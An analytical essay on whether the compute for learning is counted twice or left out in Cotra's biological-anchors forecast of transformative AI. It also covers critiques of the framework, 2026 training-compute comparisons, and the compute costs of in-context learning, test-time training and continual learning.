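The compute for learning can enter a brain-based forecast of AI in two places. The estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s for a human brain may already include it. It is also part of the training run, because training a network by gradient descent requires a backward pass however the brain learns. A forecaster can therefore count learning twice or leave it out. With an overhead of 2× or 3×, either mistake moves the forecast date by one to two years, while other inputs can move it by decades.

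### From a brain to a training run

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI using the algorithms of 2020, and when someone could afford it. Transformative AI, or TAI, means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. For most of her estimates she used this formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

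- **F** is the compute the model uses per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Epoch AI quotes her example of reading. People read 3 or 4 words per second, so a language model that reads 3,000 to 4,000 words per second gets through about 1,000 subjective seconds in each real one. If it runs on 1,000 times the brain's FLOP/s, its F is the same as a person's.
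- **H** is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change made the model better or worse. For predicting the next word, that is less than a second. For learning to run a company, it could be years.
- **P** is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, which are mostly weights.
- **K and α** determine how many data points the model needs. Cotra's worked example uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs 6.3 times as much data.

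For F, she started with 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain and raised it to 1e16 because she thought the architectures of 2020 were somewhat less efficient than nature's.

She estimated P by noting that typical networks use 1 to 100 FLOPs per parameter in each forward pass, and guessing that a model working at human speed would need 0.1 to 10 passes per second. She chose about 30 FLOPs per parameter per second from the resulting range, which gives 3e14 parameters.

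The formula then gives 1,700 × (3e14)^0.8, or about 6.5e14 data points. With a horizon of 32 subjective seconds, training takes 1e16 × 32 × 6.5e14, or about 2e32 FLOP. Cotra combined whole probability distributions instead of multiplying central values, and her median for this horizon was lower, at 1e31 FLOP.

Here are her six anchors. The last column shows roughly how much more training compute each would require if the brain estimate doubled.

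| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP | Weight | If the brain estimate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain compute from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 1e28 | 5% | 2× |
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes per data point | 1e31 | 20% | 3.5× |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3e33 | 10% | 2× |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3e34 | 30% | 3.5× |
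| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years per data point | 1e38 | 15% | 3.5× |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% | 2× |

She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. The three horizon anchors are more sensitive to the brain estimate because a larger F also implies a larger P, and a larger model needs more data.

Epoch AI's summary of the framework gives medians of 1e32 for the short horizon and 1e37 for the long horizon. Each differs from Cotra's median by a factor of ten, which is more than the overhead for gradient descent.

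The lifetime anchor begins with the 1e24 FLOP that a brain performs in about a billion seconds. Cotra multiplied this by roughly 1,000, partly because AI systems need far more experience than people do. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, was trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 100 lifetimes of 32 years to read. She also thought human technology tends to be less efficient than nature, especially in making things rather than running them, and that babies may be born with useful knowledge that a machine would have to learn.

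This gave a median of 1e27 FLOP. She then lowered the probability of amounts of compute that companies could already afford, because a company would probably have built transformative AI by then if so little were enough. That raised the median to 1e28 FLOP.

### Does the framework count learning twice?

The lifetime anchor's compute total needs no extra factor for the backward pass, because the 1e15 FLOP/s estimate in Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy already covers learning.

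It is harder to tell how the overhead enters the horizon anchors. Cotra describes F as inference compute, meaning the compute for running a trained model, but she takes it from a brain estimate that includes learning. Her formula multiplies F by the amount of training experience, without a separate factor for the backward pass.

One of her examples confirms this. She estimates the compute needed to train a network that could learn new video games as quickly as a person, assuming 1e11 FLOP per subjective second, a horizon of one hour and at least 3 billion parameters. The formula gives 2e25 FLOP, the answer she reports. (The printed calculation uses 1e11 in place of the parameter count, which would give 4e26.) A factor of 3 for training would have raised the answer to 7e25.

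In an appendix quoted in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, she also says that the formula has no extra term for the compute needed to run the model's environment.

Whether the missing factor matters depends on what kind of model the developers need. Suppose that 1e15 FLOP/s is right for a brain that learns, and that learning has an overhead of 3×. The brain without learning would then need about 3.3e14 FLOP/s. Leaving aside the increase from 1e15 to 1e16, the compute for each subjective second of training would be:

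| Kind of model | Correct figure | Cotra's formula | Cotra's formula with a factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps learning new skills after training | 3e15 | 1e15 | 3e15 |
| Stays fixed after training | 1e15 | 1e15 | 3e15 |

The bottom right corner counts the compute for learning twice. A fixed model doesn't need the compute that a brain uses for learning, so someone who starts from the full brain estimate and then adds the backward pass gets a training estimate three times too high. The error grows to about 7× if they also use the inflated F to calculate the number of parameters, because the model then seems to need 2.4 times as much data.

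Cotra had the other kind of model in mind. She argued that a transformative AI would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and that researchers probably couldn't write an algorithm that did this directly. They would instead use meta-learning, in which gradient descent finds a network with its own, better way of learning. The compute for the network's own learning belongs in F, and gradient descent adds a backward pass on top. On her assumptions, the formula doesn't double count anything, and leaving out the backward pass makes the total about three times too low.

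Her high estimate of the data more than makes up for omitting the backward pass, at least for GPT-3. The formula gives 1.7e12 data points for a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, but OpenAI used 3e11 tokens. If each token is one data point, the formula gives a total of 6e23 FLOP without a backward pass, while the real training run took about 3e23 FLOP with one.

A later spreadsheet that builds on the framework does include the factor of 3. It assumes that a network with p parameters uses 1.5p FLOPs in a forward pass and trains on 20 tokens per parameter, so training takes 3 × 1.5p × 20p, or 90p² FLOPs, times the horizon length in tokens. With a horizon of 3 tokens, a budget of 1e29 FLOPs allows a network of 1.9e13 parameters, compared with 3.3e13 if the factor of 3 is left out. This calculation can't count the brain's learning twice, because it works out the network's size from a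 compute budget, without using a brain estimate.

### How much does it move the date?

To turn a multiplier into a delay, we need to know how fast training compute grows. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra assumes that after 2025 the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, spending on the largest training run doubles every 2 years, and better algorithms double the value of each FLOP every 2 to 3 years. Together, these trends double effective compute about every nine months.

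At that rate, each doubling of the requirement delays the forecast by nine months:

| Multiplier | Delay if only the compute per step rises | Delay if the model also needs more parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 9 months | 16 months |
| 3× | 14 months | 2.1 years |
| 10× | 2.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 100× | 5 years | 9 years |

The second column applies to an ordinary backward pass, which does more arithmetic with the same weights. The third column applies if learning in the brain depends on more adjustable quantities than the static estimate includes. Cotra ties the number of parameters to F, so multiplying F by 10 multiplies the training compute by about 63.

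Kording's tunable ion channels are an extreme case, because they would raise his brain estimate 100,000-fold. Multiplying F by that factor would delay the forecast by about 12 years. Multiplying P by it instead would also require 10,000 times as much data, which would bring the total delay to 22 years.

But some kinds of overhead should not increase P, even though they do under Cotra's fixed ratio. A network that settles for 50 steps before each weight change uses about 100 times the compute of a forward pass, but it has no extra weights to train. Including this overhead in F and then dividing by 30 to get P would add four years to the forecast without justification.

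These delays assume steady growth. Cotra expected the fall in prices to level off after a million-fold improvement, and spending to stop growing at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Once growth slowed, each doubling would take longer than nine months.

The other inputs are much less certain than the factor for gradient descent. Carlsmith's range for standard neuron signalling, 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, is equivalent to 10 years of growth on its own, or 18 years if the number of parameters changes too. The horizon length ranges from 1 to 1e9 subjective seconds, a range equivalent to 22 years of growth.

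Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. A transformative model would need some skills that take seconds and others that take years, and nobody knows how much of its training the slow ones would need. In a simple model she tried, a fraction q of the training examples teach skills that take one second, the same fraction of the remaining examples teach skills that take ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. If each doubling of the horizon delays the forecast by nine months, lowering q from 0.8 to 0.2 delays it by 13 years.

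*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* concludes that horizon lengths are quite hard to use for quantitative predictions of training compute, though they may still give some qualitative insight.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra's distribution for training compute spans more than 20 orders of magnitude when all the anchors are combined. Her median date for transformative AI was 2052, which she rounded to 2050, with a 10% chance that it would arrive by 2031 and a 22% chance that it would not arrive this century. Fourteen months is very small compared with that range of dates.

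### Byrnes and the lifetime anchor

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%, but Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks it is the best anchor for AI that learns the way a brain does. He compares the human genome to the source code of a machine-learning program, and a childhood to the training run. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the code, but each brain has to run it only once. So if researchers wrote a comparable program, they could estimate its training compute by multiplying Carlsmith's FLOP/s estimate by about a billion seconds.

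Cotra's main objection is that AI systems need far more data than people do. This is a good reason to raise the estimate for systems like GPT-3, but it is a weaker objection to Byrnes, because he is describing a different algorithm that needs about as much experience as a person does.

Cotra also thought researchers were unlikely to design a large model that learned as efficiently as a baby, because she saw no plausible way to improve data efficiency that much within a few years. Byrnes estimated how much compute the program would need once someone had written it, not how hard it would be to write, so his argument doesn't remove this problem. Developers would probably also need many attempts. A thousand full-length test runs would take 1e27 FLOP, the same as Cotra's estimate before she ruled out the amounts that companies could already afford.

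The learning overhead matters less here than anywhere else in the framework. If 1e15 FLOP/s already includes learning, the overhead adds nothing. If the true overhead were 100× and Carlsmith had missed all of it, a lifetime would take 1e26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about ten notable models would exceed that amount by 2026. So if Byrnes is right, developers lack the algorithm but already have enough compute, even if Carlsmith's estimate left out a large learning overhead.

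### Is the brain a useful guide at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, rejected the approach in a 2021 essay, arguing that brains and computers use computation so differently that we can infer very little about how much a machine needs from how much a brain needs. Scott Alexander set out the debate on his blog Astral Codex Ten in *Biological Anchors* in 2022, and returned to it four years later in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky also expected some new way of building AI to make the calculation irrelevant, much as airplanes were impossible to build in 1900 and possible by 1920. An engineer in 1900 could not have predicted that change by extrapolating the supply of steel.

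The objection is especially strong against estimates of how much compute the brain uses for learning. If neuroscientists discovered that synapses do 100 times as much computation as previously thought, Cotra's formula would delay the forecast date by up to nine years, even though nothing about AI systems would have changed.

The framework has the same problem with discoveries about AI. It sets the model's size based on the compute needed to run it, then estimates when developers could afford to train a model that large. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that developers should train language models on more data than they had been using, about 20 tokens per parameter. For 3e14 parameters, that means 6e15 data points, nine times as many as Cotra's formula gives, which would make the forecast date more than two years later. But the discovery helped developers get better models from the same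 compute.

Holden Karnofsky, who was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replies in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the framework was meant to bound the date, not predict it exactly. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard and still finds the method useful. If training a huge network with known methods would eventually work, the date when that becomes affordable is a rough upper limit, because a better method would only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky could accept this and still object to treating the median as a best guess.

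The limit is only rough, because it assumes that a network with enough parameters and data would learn the necessary skills. Cotra thought there was about a 90% chance that the amount of computation in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough. Her best evidence was that AI systems had already matched some abilities that animals evolved, such as recognising objects, with far less computation than evolution used.

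The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist made the more practical complaint that the forecast looks complicated but depends on a few inputs. He thought the most important was Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing. He also noticed that Cotra said she had done very little research on algorithmic progress, and that she had based her estimate of it mainly on one paper about image recognition.

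The main error turned out to be the estimate of algorithmic progress. According to Alexander, Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, while later estimates were 200%, a threefold improvement each year. Over the six years from 2020 to 2026, the first rate multiplies the value of each FLOP by 5 and the second by about 730. These differ by a factor of 150, which is 50 times the factor of 3 for the backward pass.

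Two years after Cotra's report, Marius Hobbhahn, who had measured the backward pass for Epoch AI, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also thought the model understated uncertainty because it used single values rather than ranges for variables such as the rate at which compute gets cheaper.

Alexander is less critical of the anchors than Yudkowsky was. He points out that the highest and lowest largely cancel out, and that using only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the forecast. He says it is still hard to tell whether this reflects good judgement or luck. He also notes that no new method has yet replaced the approach Cotra was extrapolating. Yudkowsky was nevertheless right that her dates were too late. He had argued that either deep learning would succeed sooner than she expected or researchers would find something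 better, and deep learning does seem to be succeeding sooner.

### The anchors in 2026

*My picture of the present in AI* estimates about 1e27 FLOP for the training of two leading 2026 models, Mythos and Spud. 200,000 H100 chips running for three months at 40% of their maximum speed could perform about that many operations. The figure already includes the backward pass, because it counts every operation the chips perform.

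At 1e27 FLOP, this is 1,000 times Carlsmith's estimate of the compute of a human childhood, and equal to Cotra's first median for the lifetime anchor. But her medians assume 2020 algorithms, and newer algorithms achieve more per FLOP. If algorithms improve threefold each year, 1e27 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 7e29 FLOP in 2020.

| Anchor | Cotra's median | Compared with a 2026 training run worth 7e29 | Date reached at recent growth rates |
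|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 70 times less | Already passed |
| Short horizon | 1e31 | 14 times more | 2027 |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 | 40,000 times more | About 2031 |
| Long horizon | 1e38 | 140 million times more | About 2034 |

The dates assume that effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold each year, the rate Alexander quotes from Epoch AI's data. At that rate, a factor of 3 for the backward pass delays each date by less than six months, and a factor of 100 delays it by about two years.

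The later dates are probably too early. Part of the recent growth came from longer training runs, which can't keep lengthening indefinitely. Power and chips may also limit the largest runs. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* found that projected US data centres could support runs of 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP, with probably enough chips for 9e29. At the recent growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, excluding algorithmic progress, runs would grow from 1e27 FLOP to about 2e29 in 2030, so the next few years look feasible. Reaching the long-horizon median by 2034 would then require runs to grow roughly another 150-fold.

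Cotra's more precise test for transformative AI is that the economy grows ten times as fast as before, which has not yet happened. Training compute has already passed the median of the lifetime anchor, which is some evidence that the anchor was too low for systems trained in the current way. This isn't evidence against Byrnes's view, because nobody has trained a brain-like algorithm at that scale.

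Horizon lengths may matter less than Cotra feared. The leading models still get much of their ability from predicting the next token, which gives feedback almost immediately, yet they can now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Alexander treats the length of such tasks as Cotra's horizon length and concludes that a horizon of seconds is no longer plausible. But her horizon length is the amount of experience a model needs for each lesson, not the length of the tasks it can finish. If models learn mainly from short lessons and can still do long tasks, that favors her short-horizon anchor. But developers also train these models on longer tasks, so the evidence is mixed.

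Several forecasts have moved earlier for reasons other than a new estimate of the brain's compute. In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040. In 2023, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published a version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox put Epoch AI's newer growth figures into Davidson's model and got 2030.

Forecasters can also use evidence that doesn't depend on the brain, such as the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures team, a forecasting group, guessed that AI would seriously begin to improve itself once it could handle tasks that take a person between a few weeks and a few months. A better estimate of how much compute the brain uses for learning would not change that guess.

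## Must an AI system pay for learning all the time?

A developer can train an AI model, fix its weights, and then run it for years without using any more compute on learning. A brain keeps changing as it works. So a machine that only has to do what a brain can already do needs less compute than one that also has to learn like a brain. If the static network needs 1e15 FLOP/s and backpropagation triples that, fixing the weights saves 2e15 FLOP/s, or two thirds of the total.

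Carlsmith includes learning in his compute estimate because brains also learn new tasks, but he notes that many tasks end before the slower kinds of plasticity take effect. An estimate for those tasks alone can leave out slower plasticity. Even a machine that never learns a new task might need some plasticity, because some changes at synapses last a few seconds or less and may help with working memory, such as keeping a phone number in mind.

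The saving would be larger if, as Kording suggested, constant self-updating is the brain's main burden and artificial systems need less of it. In Open Philanthropy's notes, he says that roughly half of the brain's hardware processes vision, and that computers can already do much of that job with very modest compute. The other half may not be especially difficult either. If updating took 99% of a 1e15 FLOP/s budget, a fixed system would need only 1e13 FLOP/s. But Kording offered the idea that updating dominates only as a possibility, and under his own estimate of a 2× overhead, a fixed system would save only half the compute.

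A machine can also postpone its learning. Suppose a computer that performs 1e15 FLOP/s works for 16 hours a day and saves the most useful 10% of its experience. Training on those 1.6 hours with backpropagation takes three times as much compute as processing them the first time, so the computer could finish in 4.8 hours overnight without ever needing more than 1e15 FLOP/s.

### Sharing one training run

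Every child has to learn to read, but a developer can train one model and copy its weights. If training takes C FLOPs and each of N copies runs at R FLOP/s for t seconds, each copy's share of the training is C/N and its running cost is R × t. The share is smaller than the running cost when

N > C / (R × t).

At 1e15 FLOP/s, a copy uses about 3.2e22 FLOPs in a year. Here is how many copies it takes to break even:

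| Training run | Copies needed, running for a year each | Training share per copy with a million copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1e24 FLOPs (one human childhood) | 32 | 0.003% of running cost |
| 1e27 FLOPs (a leading 2026 model) | 32,000 | 3% of running cost |
| 1e31 FLOPs (Cotra's short-horizon median) | 320 million | 320 times running cost |

If the developer replaced the model every six months, it would need twice as many copies.

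32,000 copies is not many for the 1e27 FLOP run. The computers that completed it in three months could run about 130,000 copies at 1e15 FLOP/s each, and would break even after another three months.

If a million copies instead learned all the time at an overhead of 3×, the extra compute would be 6.3e28 FLOPs a year, 63 times the whole training run. Much of it would go into learning the same things a million times. The copies could avoid this by sending their experiences to the developer, who would train one new model for all of them.

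Sharing updates between copies doesn't help with what only one copy needs to know, such as the habits of a particular office. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*. Even if a developer updated a chatbot every hour, it would still be the same for every user, whereas each person's brain learns from that person's own life.

### Learning in the context window

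An interview from Snorkel AI lists three ways for a language model to adapt after training. It can use its context (the text it is given), store information in outside notes and databases, or change its weights. Learning from the context is the most common. A user can explain a new file format or give a few examples, and the model follows them without its weights changing.

The compute for this goes into attention. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer stores two lists of numbers for every token it has read, a key and a value. For each new token, the layer compares a third list, the query, with all the earlier keys. It then averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys best match the query.

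If each list has d numbers, the comparison and the averaging take about 4d FLOPs per earlier token. A typical layer has about 12d² weights, which take 24d² FLOPs for each new token. With T tokens in the context, the overhead compared with running the weights alone is therefore about 1 + T/(6d). For d = 10,000:

| Tokens in context | Reading time for a person | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 minutes | 1.02× |
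| 60,000 | 5 hours | 2× |
| 1 million | 80 hours | 18× |
| 25 million | a working year | about 420× |

Memory use grows in the same proportion. With a million tokens in the context, the stored keys and values contain 17 times as many numbers as the weights. Developers can reduce both compute and memory use, for example by restricting most layers to recent tokens, but the model may then miss older information.

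Learning from context takes very little compute for a short instruction, but more than backpropagation's 3× for anything longer than about 120,000 tokens. It also becomes less reliable as the context grows. *Select-TTT* (2026) reports that in benchmark studies, models use far less context than their advertised limits.

Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain one reason in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*. Attention turns each match score into a weight by taking its exponential. If the relevant token scores 5 points more than every other token, its weight is e⁵, or about 148, times as large as each of theirs. It then gets 60% of the attention among 100 other tokens, but only 1.5% among 10,000. To get 60% among 10,000, it would need a lead of 9.6 points. In the paper's tests, models with up to 8 billion weights became much worse at finding a bug as the surrounding code grew longer.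 Letting them write out more reasoning before answering made little difference with long inputs, because the extra reasoning relied on the same diluted attention.

### Changing weights during use

Test-time training changes some of a model's weights while it works on a particular input. Bansal and colleagues calculate that updating all the weights once on a long context takes as much compute as generating 1.2 times as many tokens as the context contains, or 120,000 tokens for a context of 100,000. (The ratio is below 3, probably because each generated token attends to the entire context, while tokens in the training pass attend to only half of it on average.) The update also changes the keys and values, so the model has to compute them all again.

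One solution is to update only the weights that produce the queries. The model processes the context once, stores the keys and values, and is then trained to predict the next token on short random passages from it. This can widen the gap between the relevant token's attention score and those of other tokens. On two sets of long-document tasks, the method raised the average score of a model with 4 billion weights by 12.6 and 14.1 percentage points. It also did better than spending the same compute on written reasoning.

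Tandon and colleagues replace most of the attention with weight changes. Their model can attend only to the latest 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it takes a gradient step on its next-token predictions, which stores some of what it has read in its weights. Only the last quarter of its layers change, and each of these also has a fixed set of weights to protect what the model learned in training.

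A backward pass through a quarter of the network takes about half as much compute as a full forward pass, so learning raises the total to roughly 1.5 times that of a forward pass alone, however long the text. At 128,000 tokens, the model processed text 2.7 times as fast as a model with full attention and predicted it slightly better.

It was much worse at remembering details. When the researchers hid a passkey in 128,000 tokens of text, it found the key 6% of the time, compared with 99% for a model with full attention. A model with the same short attention span and no weight changes found it 7% of the time, so the updates didn't help with exact recall. People also remember the gist of a lecture better than its wording, but they would be better than this model at remembering a detail they knew they would need.

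This weakness may not apply to all test-time training. In *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026), models with up to 1.3 billion weights found a passkey more than 90% of the time in texts eight times as long as their training texts.

Preparing a model to learn during use also slows its original training. Tandon and colleagues train the starting weights to work well after the updates, which requires calculating gradients of gradients. On texts of 8,000 tokens, this took 3.4 times as long as ordinary training. But all copies of a model share this training, so the extra time could be worthwhile if there are many copies.

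*In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) updates weights without a backward pass. Each weight changes in proportion to its input multiplied by a target based on the tokens that come next, much like a Hebbian rule with an outside signal. Updating a weight takes about as much arithmetic as using it, and only one set of weights in some of the layers is updated. The slowdown and extra memory were negligible, but the benefit was also small. With 128,000 tokens of context, accuracy on a standard test rose from 74.8% to 77.0%. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) likewise calculates its weight change directly from the prompt, before the model starts to answer.

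These low overheads are for temporary learning. *In-Place Test-Time Training* resets the weights at the end of each document, so nothing the model learns from one document carries over to the next.

### Making the changes last

Keeping the changes is harder, because new learning can damage old skills. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes this forgetting as sudden and complete, and as inevitable in large language models as it was in tiny networks 35 years ago. *Thomson* (2026) reports that large models now tend to lose particular abilities slowly instead. A developer could easily miss this gradual loss.

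*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on a model with 8 billion weights. The model learned to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions. A method that only rewrote the model's instructions raised its financial score by almost 40%, but the model lost nearly all that gain during the biology stage. In-Place Test-Time Training didn't steadily improve the model's performance on the new tasks.

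Self-distillation was the most stable method and the only one that finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. It uses the model from the previous stage as a teacher and discourages the new version from drifting too far from it during training. The teacher's forward pass would raise the overhead from 3× to about 4×.

But self-distillation was bad at replacing outdated facts. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's better answers, replaced them best in a test on facts that had changed in Wikipedia over several months. However, unreliable rewards could easily disrupt it, and it takes more compute because the model has to try each question several times. With eight attempts per question, each taking one pass to produce and three to learn from, it would need 32 times as much compute as answering once.

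Another way to limit forgetting is rehearsal, which mixes old examples with new ones. Adding one old example for every new one would double the overhead of backpropagation to 6×. *CLaaS* (2026) rehearses experiences the model collected during use.

Lasting changes also make it harder for copies of a network to share one set of weights. If a million copies of a network with 1e14 weights all learned different things, storing them separately would take 1e20 numbers instead of 1e14. A low-rank update needs far less space because it builds the change to each layer from two thin tables of numbers. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a typical update might need 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

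Some companies may prefer fixed weights anyway. Gabe Goodhart, a chief architect at IBM, says in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that customers trust a model because they expect what worked yesterday to work today. A model that kept learning could behave differently for different users.

### Which kinds of human learning can AI reproduce?

Models can follow new instructions from a few examples, with little extra compute. They can also recall details from a long text better than most people. But once the text leaves the context, they lose anything they haven't saved in notes or weights.

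Current AI systems only partly get better at a job as they do it. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gave models sequences of related problems and compared their scores with those of the same models starting afresh each time. The best system, which simply kept its whole history in the context, achieved 25.4% of the possible improvement. A system that maintained a playbook of lessons cost twice as much to run and achieved 8.6%, so spending more on memory doesn't necessarily produce more learning.

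The best system clearly learned to forecast sales and to map which radio channels were in use, but it learned little about poker opponents, a software codebase or the patterns in disease studies. Models also tended to hold on to early mistakes, even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested agents with fixed weights on 120 professional tasks, each made up of five linked assignments. The agents kept notes and reusable skills as they worked. The best system passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks. These scores measure learning less directly, because an agent can also fail an assignment that is too hard for it.

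Self-distillation preserved three skills in one fairly small model, far fewer than a person builds up over a career. In 2025, according to Transformer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that wouldn't be solved within a few years, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The published results don't yet show one, but they leave out the newest models, and neither of the two workplace benchmarks tested systems that change their weights.

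A person who picks up an unexpectedly light box corrects their grip almost at once. *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (NYU CDS, 2026) describes a robot's model of the world that can respond to such surprises while the robot is planning. Responding during planning is closer to how people adapt than retraining the robot afterwards, but it covers only a small part of motor learning.

**Choosing what to learn.** Toddlers choose what to focus on, and they switch between watching other people and trying things themselves. The Indian Express article *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own* reports on a 2026 paper by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik, who argue that engineers still make most of these choices for AI systems. They propose a controller that would decide when a system observes, acts or learns. Agents can already choose which lessons to write in their notes, but that choice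 is much narrower than deciding what to explore.
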